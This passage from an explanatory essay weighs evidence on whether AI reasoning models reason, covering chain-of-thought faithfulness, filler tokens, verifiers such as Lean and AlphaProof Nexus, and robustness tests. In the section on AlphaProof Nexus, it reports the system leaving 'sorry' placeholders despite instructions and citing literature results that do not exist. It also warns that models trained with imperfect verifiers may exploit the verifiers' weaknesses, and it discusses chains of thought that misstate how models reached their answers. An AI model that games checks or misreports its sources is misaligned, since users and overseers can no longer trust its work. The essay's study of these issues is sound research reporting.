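A larger model may need the steps less. On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain of thought changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than it changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters. Lanham and colleagues concluded that chains of thought often become less "faithful" as models improve, meaning they give a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer. A capable model may already have the answer before it writes anything, like an adult who knows 7 × 8 but writes out the steps for a child.

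More recent models write far longer chains of thought, and much of the text seems to have little effect on their answers. In a 2025 experiment reported by Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested leading reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions, and that removing half of them barely reduced performance.

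By that figure, between 40% and 70% of the steps have more than a minimal effect. Even a step that has no effect on one answer may have a purpose. An accountant who adds a column twice and gets the same total didn't need the second addition, but couldn't have known that beforehand. To find out whether a model's checks are useful, researchers would have to look at cases where its first attempt was wrong.

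### Dots and irrelevant steps

A chain of thought might also help just because it is long. Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer, which performs a fixed number of rounds of calculation at each token in its input. Extra tokens therefore allow more calculation before the answer, whatever those tokens are. Lanham and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots, and found no gain in accuracy. Rewording the chain did little harm. In that model, the benefit apparently came from the content of the steps, not from the extra tokens or the exact wording.

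Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to use the extra room for computation. They trained a tiny transformer, with 34 million parameters, from scratch to say whether any three pairs of digits in a list add up to zero in both positions, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three pairs qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

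On lists of twelve entries, each of three digits, the model answered every test question correctly when given a row of dots. Without dots it scored 66%, close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the training data. A list of twelve contains 66 pairs of entries. The network can use each dot to add one pair, doing all the additions in parallel, and then check in its next layer whether any third entry completes the sum. When the researchers froze the trained network and retrained only its final attention layer to answer with fewer dots, accuracy rose with the number of dots available, so the network was storing useful results at the dots. On an easier puzzle, the model scored 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler tokens and 95.1% with a chain of thought.

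The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions that broke the problem into independent parts. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on a slightly longer version of the puzzle, no better than without them. Training on solutions in which each step depended on the last, as steps in human working usually do, did not help either. At the time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

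Larger models have since begun to benefit without any such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports tests of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions that required adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 tokens of counting raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about the position of letters, DeepSeek's score rose from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question. The gains are modest, but on at least some tasks the 2023 result no longer holds.

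Kambhampati's group asked what happens if a model learns from steps that have nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with 500 million parameters, again from scratch, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training examples included a record of every square a standard search algorithm had considered, so the researchers could use a computer to check each step a model wrote. They trained one set of models on correct records and another on records swapped between mazes, so that each maze came with the steps for a different maze, followed by the correct path for its own.

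The models trained on irrelevant steps did about as well as the others, and did better on kinds of maze absent from their training. Models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found the right path. Further training with rewards for correct paths, similar to DeepSeek's method, made the models more accurate without making their steps more valid. The length of the written steps was only weakly related to how much computation a maze required, which is evidence against treating a long chain of thought as a sign of effort.

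The researchers made the swap in the training data, and each model still wrote its own steps before it answered. The result shows that a model can learn to solve these problems without ever seeing a relevant step, but not that a trained model ignores what it writes. This is a problem for proponents of human-like reasoning and for some of their critics. Like the invented Program B, the model trained on irrelevant steps had transfer without valid steps. Its steps were nonsense as an account of the maze, yet its performance carried over better to unfamiliar mazes.

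However, a small network trained only on mazes is very different from a commercial product. Outsiders cannot easily repeat these experiments on the best systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released a summary of the chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest products.

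### Calculation that the text leaves out

A model may have reasoned even if its written steps don't report how it got its answer. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's explanations of their own thinking are often inaccurate, and Kambhampati and colleagues cite this work themselves. A chess player can work out a winning move and still give a muddled account of it. To learn whether a model has done something similar, researchers have to examine its internal computation.

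In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which they traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin" straight away, but the researchers found an intermediate pattern of activity that represented Texas, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently gone through an intermediate step that caused its answer.

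The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which was not the calculation it had actually performed. These examples are short, and the researchers said that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A critic could also call the Dallas example two retrievals in a row, although using one retrieved fact to retrieve another is more than a single lookup can do.

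Hidden calculation does have a limit that can be predicted from the mechanism. A transformer goes through a fixed number of layers at each token, so without writing anything down it can only solve problems that divide into calculations it can do in parallel. Filler dots make room for more parallel calculations but do not lift this restriction, as Pfau and colleagues explain. Suppose someone lines up ten numbered cups, makes a thousand swaps and asks for the final order. Each swap acts on the result of the previous one. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, a transformer of a given size cannot solve such problems at every length, with or without dots, but it can if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back.

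For long problems of this type, then, the chain of thought has to carry information, though possibly in a form people can't read. The experiments in which text made little difference mostly involved problems that a model could solve in one go or divide into parallel parts. Their results are a poor guide to tasks that take hours and thousands of dependent steps, such as running a research project. The more ambitious forecasts depend on AI doing that kind of work.

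Researchers disagree about what makes a chain of thought faithful. In a common test, they slip a hint into a question and count the chain as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this is too strict, because a chain can leave out the hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. One of its checks replaces the entire chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain affected the answer. A chain can be incomplete without being false, and in either case the model may have reasoned well or not at all.

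### General reasoning and timelines

In June 2024, before the release of the first reasoning model, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* explained what these doubts would mean for forecasts. It defined general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thought together with the ability to apply it in new situations. Some forecasters had used trends in existing systems to predict that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The paper argued that if AI continued to lack general reasoning, at least one breakthrough would still be needed, and those trends could not show when it would come.

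The evidence for a limit looked fairly good at the time. Language models did badly at rearranging coloured blocks, scheduling meetings and solving Chollet's visual puzzles. When researchers disguised the block problems by changing the vocabulary, even the largest models got almost none right, which suggested that their earlier successes came from similar examples in the training data. The author noted that the disguises were unfair because they used odd phrases, such as having one object "feast" another, and that people would have struggled with some of them too.

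Another, less worrying explanation was that small errors compound over many steps. If a model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, it will complete a 15-step task about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). At an error rate of 1%, it will complete the task about 86% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability, even without a breakthrough. The author was unsure which explanation was right, and gave a 65% chance that the existing approach, with tools, would improve enough to do original AI research.

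OpenAI released an early version of o1 that autumn, and it did much better on the block problems, disguised or not. In a review 18 months after the original article, the author judged that essentially all of the specific evidence that had seemed most convincing had stopped applying to the best models within four months. The author still thought that general reasoning matters greatly for timelines, but considered the evidence that language models have it to be much stronger than before. In the author's view, critics usually named a missing ability and the next generation of models had it.

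In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the same author goes further and sees nothing fundamental in the design of language models that would keep them from reaching AGI. If progress continues without a shortage of data or chips, the author is 85% confident that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research and 80% confident that they will do most cognitive tasks as well as most people. These are one person's estimates, and they depend on a large assumption.

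The failures that disappeared so quickly were failures of performance. They seemed to reveal a limit in the mechanism, but nobody had derived that limit from how the models work, as one can for the swapped cups. Kambhampati could reply that the newer models retrieve from a larger stock of examples, and their success on the block problems doesn't rule this out. To decide between the two accounts, researchers need problems that no stock of examples covers. The 2024 article acknowledges that its author knows of no good account of which problems those are.

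## The view that effects will be large but bounded

Someone can accept much of the critics' account and still expect AI to transform some kinds of work. On this view, a system that imitates reasoning will do very well where people can easily check its answers, and much less well elsewhere. The size of its effects then depends largely on how much of the world's work is easy to check.

### Tasks that a model can practise

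Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, argued for this view in *The promise of reasoning models*, an essay published soon after DeepSeek-R1. The essay predicts that reasoning models will become superhuman at "pure reasoning tasks". A task counts as one if the pretraining data contain plenty of relevant information and a computer can check solutions with little computation, for example by running a test suite.

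The argument is that training reasoning models takes a great many graded attempts, which are hard to get for some kinds of work. A computer can grade proofs in bulk, but a robot arm may take several minutes to make one attempt at putting a dish in a dishwasher. Some computer work is also hard to train on. Manuals explain how to use video editing software, but little of an editor's feel for a good cut is written down, and paying professionals to judge every attempt would be slow and expensive. Epoch AI suspects that most economically valuable work is more like video editing than mathematics, so it did not expect reasoning models to automate AI research from end to end within a few years.

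The essay gives a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will outdo the best mathematicians at proving theorems. More precisely, given any mathematical statement and 30 days, the system would find a correct proof or disproof more often than any individual mathematician. Progress since the essay appeared, including the saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4, is consistent with that forecast. The prediction that other work will lag behind is harder to score because it covers most of the economy.

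### A verifier in place of reliability

A good verifier lets people use a model that they don't trust. Kambhampati has doubts about language models' reasoning, but he recommends using them for planning if a good verifier checks their plans. In his group's design, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan, and separate programs called critics check it against the rules of the problem (*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, 2024). If they find a fault, the software adds their criticism to the prompt and the model tries again. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) recommends that the outside verifier also certify the final plan.

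Suppose a school uses a model to write a timetable and a short program to check it for clashes. The program finds that the chemistry teacher has two classes at nine on Monday, the model moves one of them, and the program checks again. When the program finds no more clashes, the timetable has none, even if the model guessed every line.

Now suppose that a model gets only 5% of its attempts right, that the attempts are independent and that the verifier never makes a mistake. The chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is

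1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

A model that succeeds on only 5% of its attempts has become part of a system that succeeds 95% of the time. If the software stops at the first success, it makes about 19 attempts on average.

Mathematicians have a nearly perfect verifier in Lean, a programming language for proofs whose compiler checks every logical step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus combines Lean with a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A mathematician supplies a theorem in Lean, with the word "sorry" where the proof should go. The model drafts a proof, runs the compiler, reads any error messages and revises the draft. The proof counts only if it compiles and no "sorry" remains.

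Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an elaborate version of this system on 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. This version also ranks its partial proofs and can call AlphaProof, an earlier program trained on olympiad-level theorems. It solved nine of the problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each, excluding the cost of the 344 failures. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. These success rates, 2.5% and 9%, would be of little use if experts had to read hundreds of long, plausible proofs to find the correct ones.

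The failed attempts show how much the verifier contributed. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a smaller theorem that restated the original in slightly different words, then left "sorry" in place of its proof. It did this even when told not to. On several problems it relied on results that it described as established in the literature, but the researchers found that these did not exist. This is the kind of imitated reasoning that critics describe, and a tired referee might have accepted some of it. But every step in the nine finished proofs is valid, so the system as a whole can produce valid steps even if the model's own chain of thought is not valid.

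However, a verifier can only select from what the model produces. Smaller models in a simple loop with Lean solved none of the nine problems, and neither did AlphaProof on its own. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same simple loop solved all nine, although it cost more than the elaborate version on two of them. Lean provided the same guarantee each time, so the difference came from how often the model produced a good idea.

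Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is the one mathematicians meant. In two of the Erdős problems, the word "density" was ambiguous, and the system found proofs under one reading before experts settled on another. It then solved the corrected versions too. It also solved a version of a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Experts still have to compare each formal statement with the original question, which is usually much quicker than checking a proof. The method does not yet work for much of mathematics, because mathematicians can so far express only a limited range of it in Lean, according to a feature in Nature.

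### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most verifiers are less strict than Lean. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the model is right with probability p. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p and f are both 5%, the chance that an accepted answer is right is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or about 51%. If the verifier passes only 1% of wrong answers, the chance is about 84%. More attempts don't raise it, because the expected ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted is the same for every attempt. After 60 attempts with the 5% verifier, the software has almost certainly accepted an answer, but that answer is wrong nearly half the time.

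The same verifier becomes less useful as problems get harder. If the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts and the verifier passes 1% of wrong answers, only about 9% of accepted answers are right. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in solutions checked first by software and then by people. The software accepted flawed solutions more often on harder benchmarks, and its scores stayed above those from the human checks however many solutions the models produced.

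Software tests also miss errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed the usual tests for two coding benchmarks. One program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it had passed because the usual tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more of the faulty programs that passed the usual tests. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts, if they had only the usual tests to select among them. The models are now old, but the limit applies to any model that has to rely on an imperfect verifier.

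The 95% figure also assumed that every attempt has the same 5% chance, whatever happened before. In practice, a model that has failed at a problem 20 times will probably fail again, because the problem is likely to be one it can't do. At the extreme, a model might always solve 5% of problems and never solve the rest, so 60 attempts would be no better than one. If a model has a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the others, its average is still 5%, but even with a perfect verifier, 60 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them.

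With an imperfect verifier, extra attempts can make the results less trustworthy. Given 100 problems of this half-and-half kind and a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers, the software accepts about six answers after one attempt at each problem, and about 84% of them are right. If it retries each problem until it accepts an answer, up to 60 attempts, it accepts about 73 answers, of which 46, or 63%, are right. By then, most new acceptances are wrong answers to problems the model cannot solve.

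Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and after that the share of faulty programs rose. Assuming that a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of four models, even if computing were free. If faulty programs do enough harm, it is best not to use the model at all.

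### Climate, management and policy

In many fields people can check only part of the work. A climate scientist can test whether a simulation's code runs correctly and whether it reproduces the temperatures of the last century, but cannot yet check its forecast for 2080. A manager who reorganises a sales team will see next year's sales, but can't be sure how much the reorganisation affected them, because a competitor may have closed in the meantime and nobody can rerun the year with the old team.

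In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that new knowledge in areas such as drug testing and economic policy may require experiments on people or organisations. Such experiments can hurt people when they go wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers expand them rapidly.

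When a plan can't be tested quickly, people usually rely on expert judgement. Suppose a committee approves every good plan and rejects half of the bad ones. If 5% of a model's plans are good, only about 10% of those the committee approves will be good. If 90% of its plans are good, the figure is about 95%. The committee adds about five percentage points in both cases, but the quality of the approved plans depends mostly on how reliable the model is. The critics' question of whether a model's methods transfer to unfamiliar problems therefore matters for this kind of work.

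A single job often includes both checkable and uncheckable work. A model might rewrite a climate simulation to run ten times faster, and users could check the new version by comparing its outputs with the original's. The same model might still be no help in choosing the simulation's assumptions.

### Limits outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect large effects, and compare AI to electricity. But they think those effects will take decades, even if models improve quickly, because companies have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations may have to change how they work. They are mainly concerned with how fast the rest of the world can make use of AI, whereas Epoch AI expects limits on what reasoning models can learn to do.

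Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners made large gains from electric power only after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required them to hire, train and manage workers differently.

In medicine, the need for safety slows the adoption of AI further. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Testing the tool on more patients from the same records would not have revealed the problem.

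DeepMind's AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. It could learn this quickly by playing against itself because a lost game harms nobody. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar loop, in which better cars can collect better data, but they have needed more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. They find this gap even in tasks like booking travel, where errors are less serious but still cost money.

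Software should be an easy case for rapid change, since programmers can test code and face few regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2026) that AI has sped up the writing of code much more than the work before and after it. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the activities they consider resistant to automation: deciding what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both. Tests can't show what a customer wanted, just as Lean couldn't show what Green meant by his problem.

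The comparison with electricity has a weakness, because people can open a new AI model in a browser without rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that having access to a model doesn't mean people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But the newsletter also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. In that case, a product change removed a barrier that might have looked like a slow-changing human habit.

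These limits also restrain some people more than others. A hospital must satisfy regulators and insurers before it uses a new tool for diagnosis, but a fraudster needs no such approval. An AI company can give its own researchers a new model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe that AI that improves its own design would lead to superintelligence, because they expect the outside bottlenecks to remain. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if this self-improvement happens.

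### Whether practice carries over

Epoch AI's forecast assumes that training models on mathematics and code improves their other work only to a limited degree. People who study geometry may learn habits that help them build a legal argument. If the same is true of models, developers could also make them better at management and policy advice by training them on problems whose answers are easy to check.

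Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They evaluated more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. They then trained copies of a single model on mathematics alone. Those that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other things, while those that learned from rewards for correct answers also did well in other subjects. This is good evidence for transfer, particularly since developers train reasoning models with such rewards. But the other subjects included science questions and coding, which also have answers that researchers can mark, so a model could improve at all of these without getting better at a task like reorganising a sales team.

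Developers can also try to make more tasks checkable. Epoch AI notes that philosophers widely regard Paul Grice's 1975 paper *Logic and Conversation* as a strong argument, even though nobody can verify it like a proof. If a language model can recognise good work of this kind, developers can use its judgements as training rewards. Epoch AI finds it plausible that models could improve greatly at legal writing, theoretical research and financial modelling this way.

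*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried something similar in medicine and science. A language model scored each answer against a checklist for that question, and the scores were used as rewards. On a benchmark of medical conversations, this worked better than training on a single overall score. But the benchmark also uses a language model and checklists to score answers, so the gains may partly reflect skill at satisfying this kind of grading. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

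The AlphaProof Nexus results from 2026 are mixed on this point. Gemini, a general-purpose model, did better in a simple loop with Lean than AlphaProof did alone, even though DeepMind had built AlphaProof specifically to prove theorems in Lean. Broad ability evidently carried over to a specialised task. Yet despite its skill at proof, the model was unreliable about sources. It invented results and attributed them to the literature, and Lean does not check such claims. These inventions come from failed attempts at very hard problems, so the model may do this less often in ordinary work.

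These results are better evidence of transfer between neighbouring subjects than of transfer to management or policy. Researchers will have trouble measuring the second kind, and developers have trouble training for it, because someone has to decide which answers were good. Researchers could ask experts to judge a few hundred plans, or wait to see how the plans turn out, but neither method can supply the millions of quick marks that made models good at mathematics.

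If transfer turns out to be strong, AI will be able to do a much wider range of work than Epoch AI predicted, but some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will remain. Even if a model could judge very well which drugs will work, testing them would still mean waiting while patients took them.

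## Whether performance holds on unfamiliar problems

Many forecasts about AI concern work unlike anything in a model's training data. If reasoning models fail at such work, the critics are right that the method sets a limit, but if they succeed, how they do it matters much less. Researchers have tested this by rewriting familiar problems, making puzzles longer, inventing new puzzles and giving models unsolved mathematical problems.

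### What makes a problem unfamiliar

Whether a problem is unfamiliar depends on what the solver has already seen, so a new problem can still be familiar. An anagram clue written for this morning's crossword is new, but a solver who has practised a thousand anagrams will know what to do with it.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a problem is unfamiliar to a closed model, because companies don't publish their training data. Even with the data, a search for the exact wording of a test question would miss a translation, or the same puzzle with different names. Companies also generate practice problems, and a few million of these may include some that closely resemble questions on a test its designers kept secret.

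*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did better on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. So the newer questions were probably no harder, and the models may have seen some of the older ones in training.

Failures on slightly altered problems are easier to interpret than successes on new ones. If a model can solve a problem but not a trivial variation of it, its method is narrow, regardless of what was in the training data. When a model solves a problem that seems new, the training data may still have contained something similar.

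### Rewritten school problems

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on large telephone bills, and versions with a remark that has no bearing on the answer. These are four of the 25 models they tested, all now old:

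| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most of the models did worse when the names and numbers changed, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of pattern matching and possible contamination. But the drop was small for the strongest models. A score of about 95% on 100 questions has a standard error of roughly two percentage points, so chance could account for o1-preview's loss of 3.3 points. Other researchers argued that a more suitable statistical test would find no significant drop, and Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that this follows from those researchers' assumptions.

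The irrelevant remarks reduced performance much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another question asked for the total cost of some school supplies at current prices, which it listed, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

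School problems rarely contain a number that the student doesn't need, so a model that has learned to use every number will usually be right. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* proposes that listeners similarly expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant, so some people might subtract the small kiwis too. Researchers would have to give people the same questions to find out how many. Fewer people would misread the question about prices, since it asks what the supplies cost now.

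In 2024, reasoning models already coped well with new numbers and extra steps, but an unusual, irrelevant remark could still mislead them. Such remarks lowered o1-preview's score by about 15 points relative to the ordinary rewritten questions, and GPT-4o's by about 32, which suggests that the newer design helped here too.

### Longer puzzles

A year later, another team at Apple, with some of the same members, lengthened a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi without changing its rules. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

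Shojaee and colleagues used this puzzle and three others: swapping the positions of two colours of checkers, rearranging blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The team gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, the accuracy of every model fell to almost zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write shorter chains of thought, though they were well below their output limit. When the prompt included the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size as without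 it.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment was at fault. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a solution for 13 discs needs about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. Some of the river puzzles also had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted every answer as a failure.

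Both objections are correct, but neither explains the main result. Most models failed before they reached nine discs, and a solution for eight needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how long their answers can be. On the river puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

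Part of the collapse might be due to occasional slips, which compound over a long answer. If a model makes an average of one slip per thousand tokens and never corrects them, its chance of a perfect answer is about 73% for 5 discs, 8% for 8 discs and almost nothing for 10. The chance falls so steeply because the solution roughly doubles in length with every disc. Slips would also explain why supplying the method didn't help, since a model can make mistakes carrying out any method.

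A constant error rate doesn't explain all the data, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but made a mistake before the 50th move with 12. In the river puzzle it produced only about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models may have seen few in training. If so, the models' performance depended on how familiar the puzzle was as well as how long it was.

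Like Chan, Lawsen notes that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials with four models. This shows that the models could produce the method, but the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so it is a poor test of what they can do with an unfamiliar problem.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed the reply as an error-ridden joke. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and an early version contained mistakes, but the objection about the impossible river crossings is still valid. Marcus sees the broader problem as distribution shift, meaning that neural networks do badly on problems that differ from their training data. As further evidence, he mentioned LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark designed to resist contamination. The models of mid-2025 scored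 zero on its hardest problems.

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's findings were wrong because they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He added that "it would be interesting to revisit those results", so he does not seem to have been referring to a full repetition of the experiment. The natural retest would use the same puzzles without the impossible ones, and include some much less famous puzzles with solutions as long as the Tower of Hanoi's.

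### Shortcuts in visual puzzles

Chollet's ARC puzzles avoid the problem of length. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a collection of simpler puzzles of this kind, built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 scored far below people on ConceptARC.

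By 2025 the gap in accuracy had closed. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 480 of the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% when it received the grids as numbers, while people, who saw them as pictures, solved 73%. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule it had found, and sorted the rules into those the designers intended, those that fitted the examples by some other pattern, and those that did not fit.

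In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that represented their colour, and removing the first two. This happened to work for all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the least frequent colours and chose the one represented by the second-smallest number. That rule gave the right answer, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the model understood the idea of a middle.

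When the models could also run Python code, about 27% of o3's correct answers and 19% of Claude's came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure for people was about 7%, but for about another 19% of their correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on shortcuts, which seems unlikely, people would have used shortcuts about as often as o3. People might also use the colour codes if they saw the puzzles as grids of numbers, but nobody has tested this.

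A model's stated rule may not be how it actually found the answer. The researchers checked this as far as they could, and the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases they examined. When given pictures, o3 with Python found the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, so accuracy alone would have understated its grasp of the concepts.

These are 2025 models, and the puzzles have been public since 2023. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limitations. The team wrote a program that builds puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as recolouring whatever lies inside a rectangle. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, checked them by hand, and tested eight models that anyone can download, including recent ones. The models averaged 54% on the old public puzzles and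 31% on the new ones. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For instance, they show counts as stripes drawn over the grid instead of as separate bars.

Each new puzzle had ten test grids, so the researchers could see whether a model had found a rule that worked for all of them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved all ten grids for 23% of the puzzles and at least one for 93%. If it had understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, it would have solved all ten for 63% of the puzzles and none for the rest. If it had got each grid right independently with the same probability, it would have solved all ten for only about 1%. It seems to have found the full rule for some puzzles and a partly correct rule, or one it applied unreliably, for many others.

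### Other signs of brittleness

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many failures like these. It separates tasks that a model plainly cannot do from "robustness" failures, in which a model does well until someone makes a minor change. For example, GPT-4o and o1-mini can pass standard tests of recognizing that someone holds a false belief, but small changes to the story can still make them fail. Models may also give different answers when someone reorders the information or slightly rewords a moral question.

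The review shows that failures occur across many subjects, but it can't show how common they are, since it collects only failures. Much of its evidence on social reasoning comes from GPT-4 and other models that companies have since replaced. People also share some of these failures, such as giving answers that depend on wording and order. Song and colleagues trace part of the models' bias to the human writing in their training data.

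In 2026, Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues published a test in Nature Communications that doesn't treat human ability as the standard. Zenil explained it in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). The model has to find the pattern behind some data, continue short sequences and generate new ones. The test is based on the idea that understanding data means compressing it. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list of results. An ideal system would find the short description whenever one exists, and predict whatever is not random.

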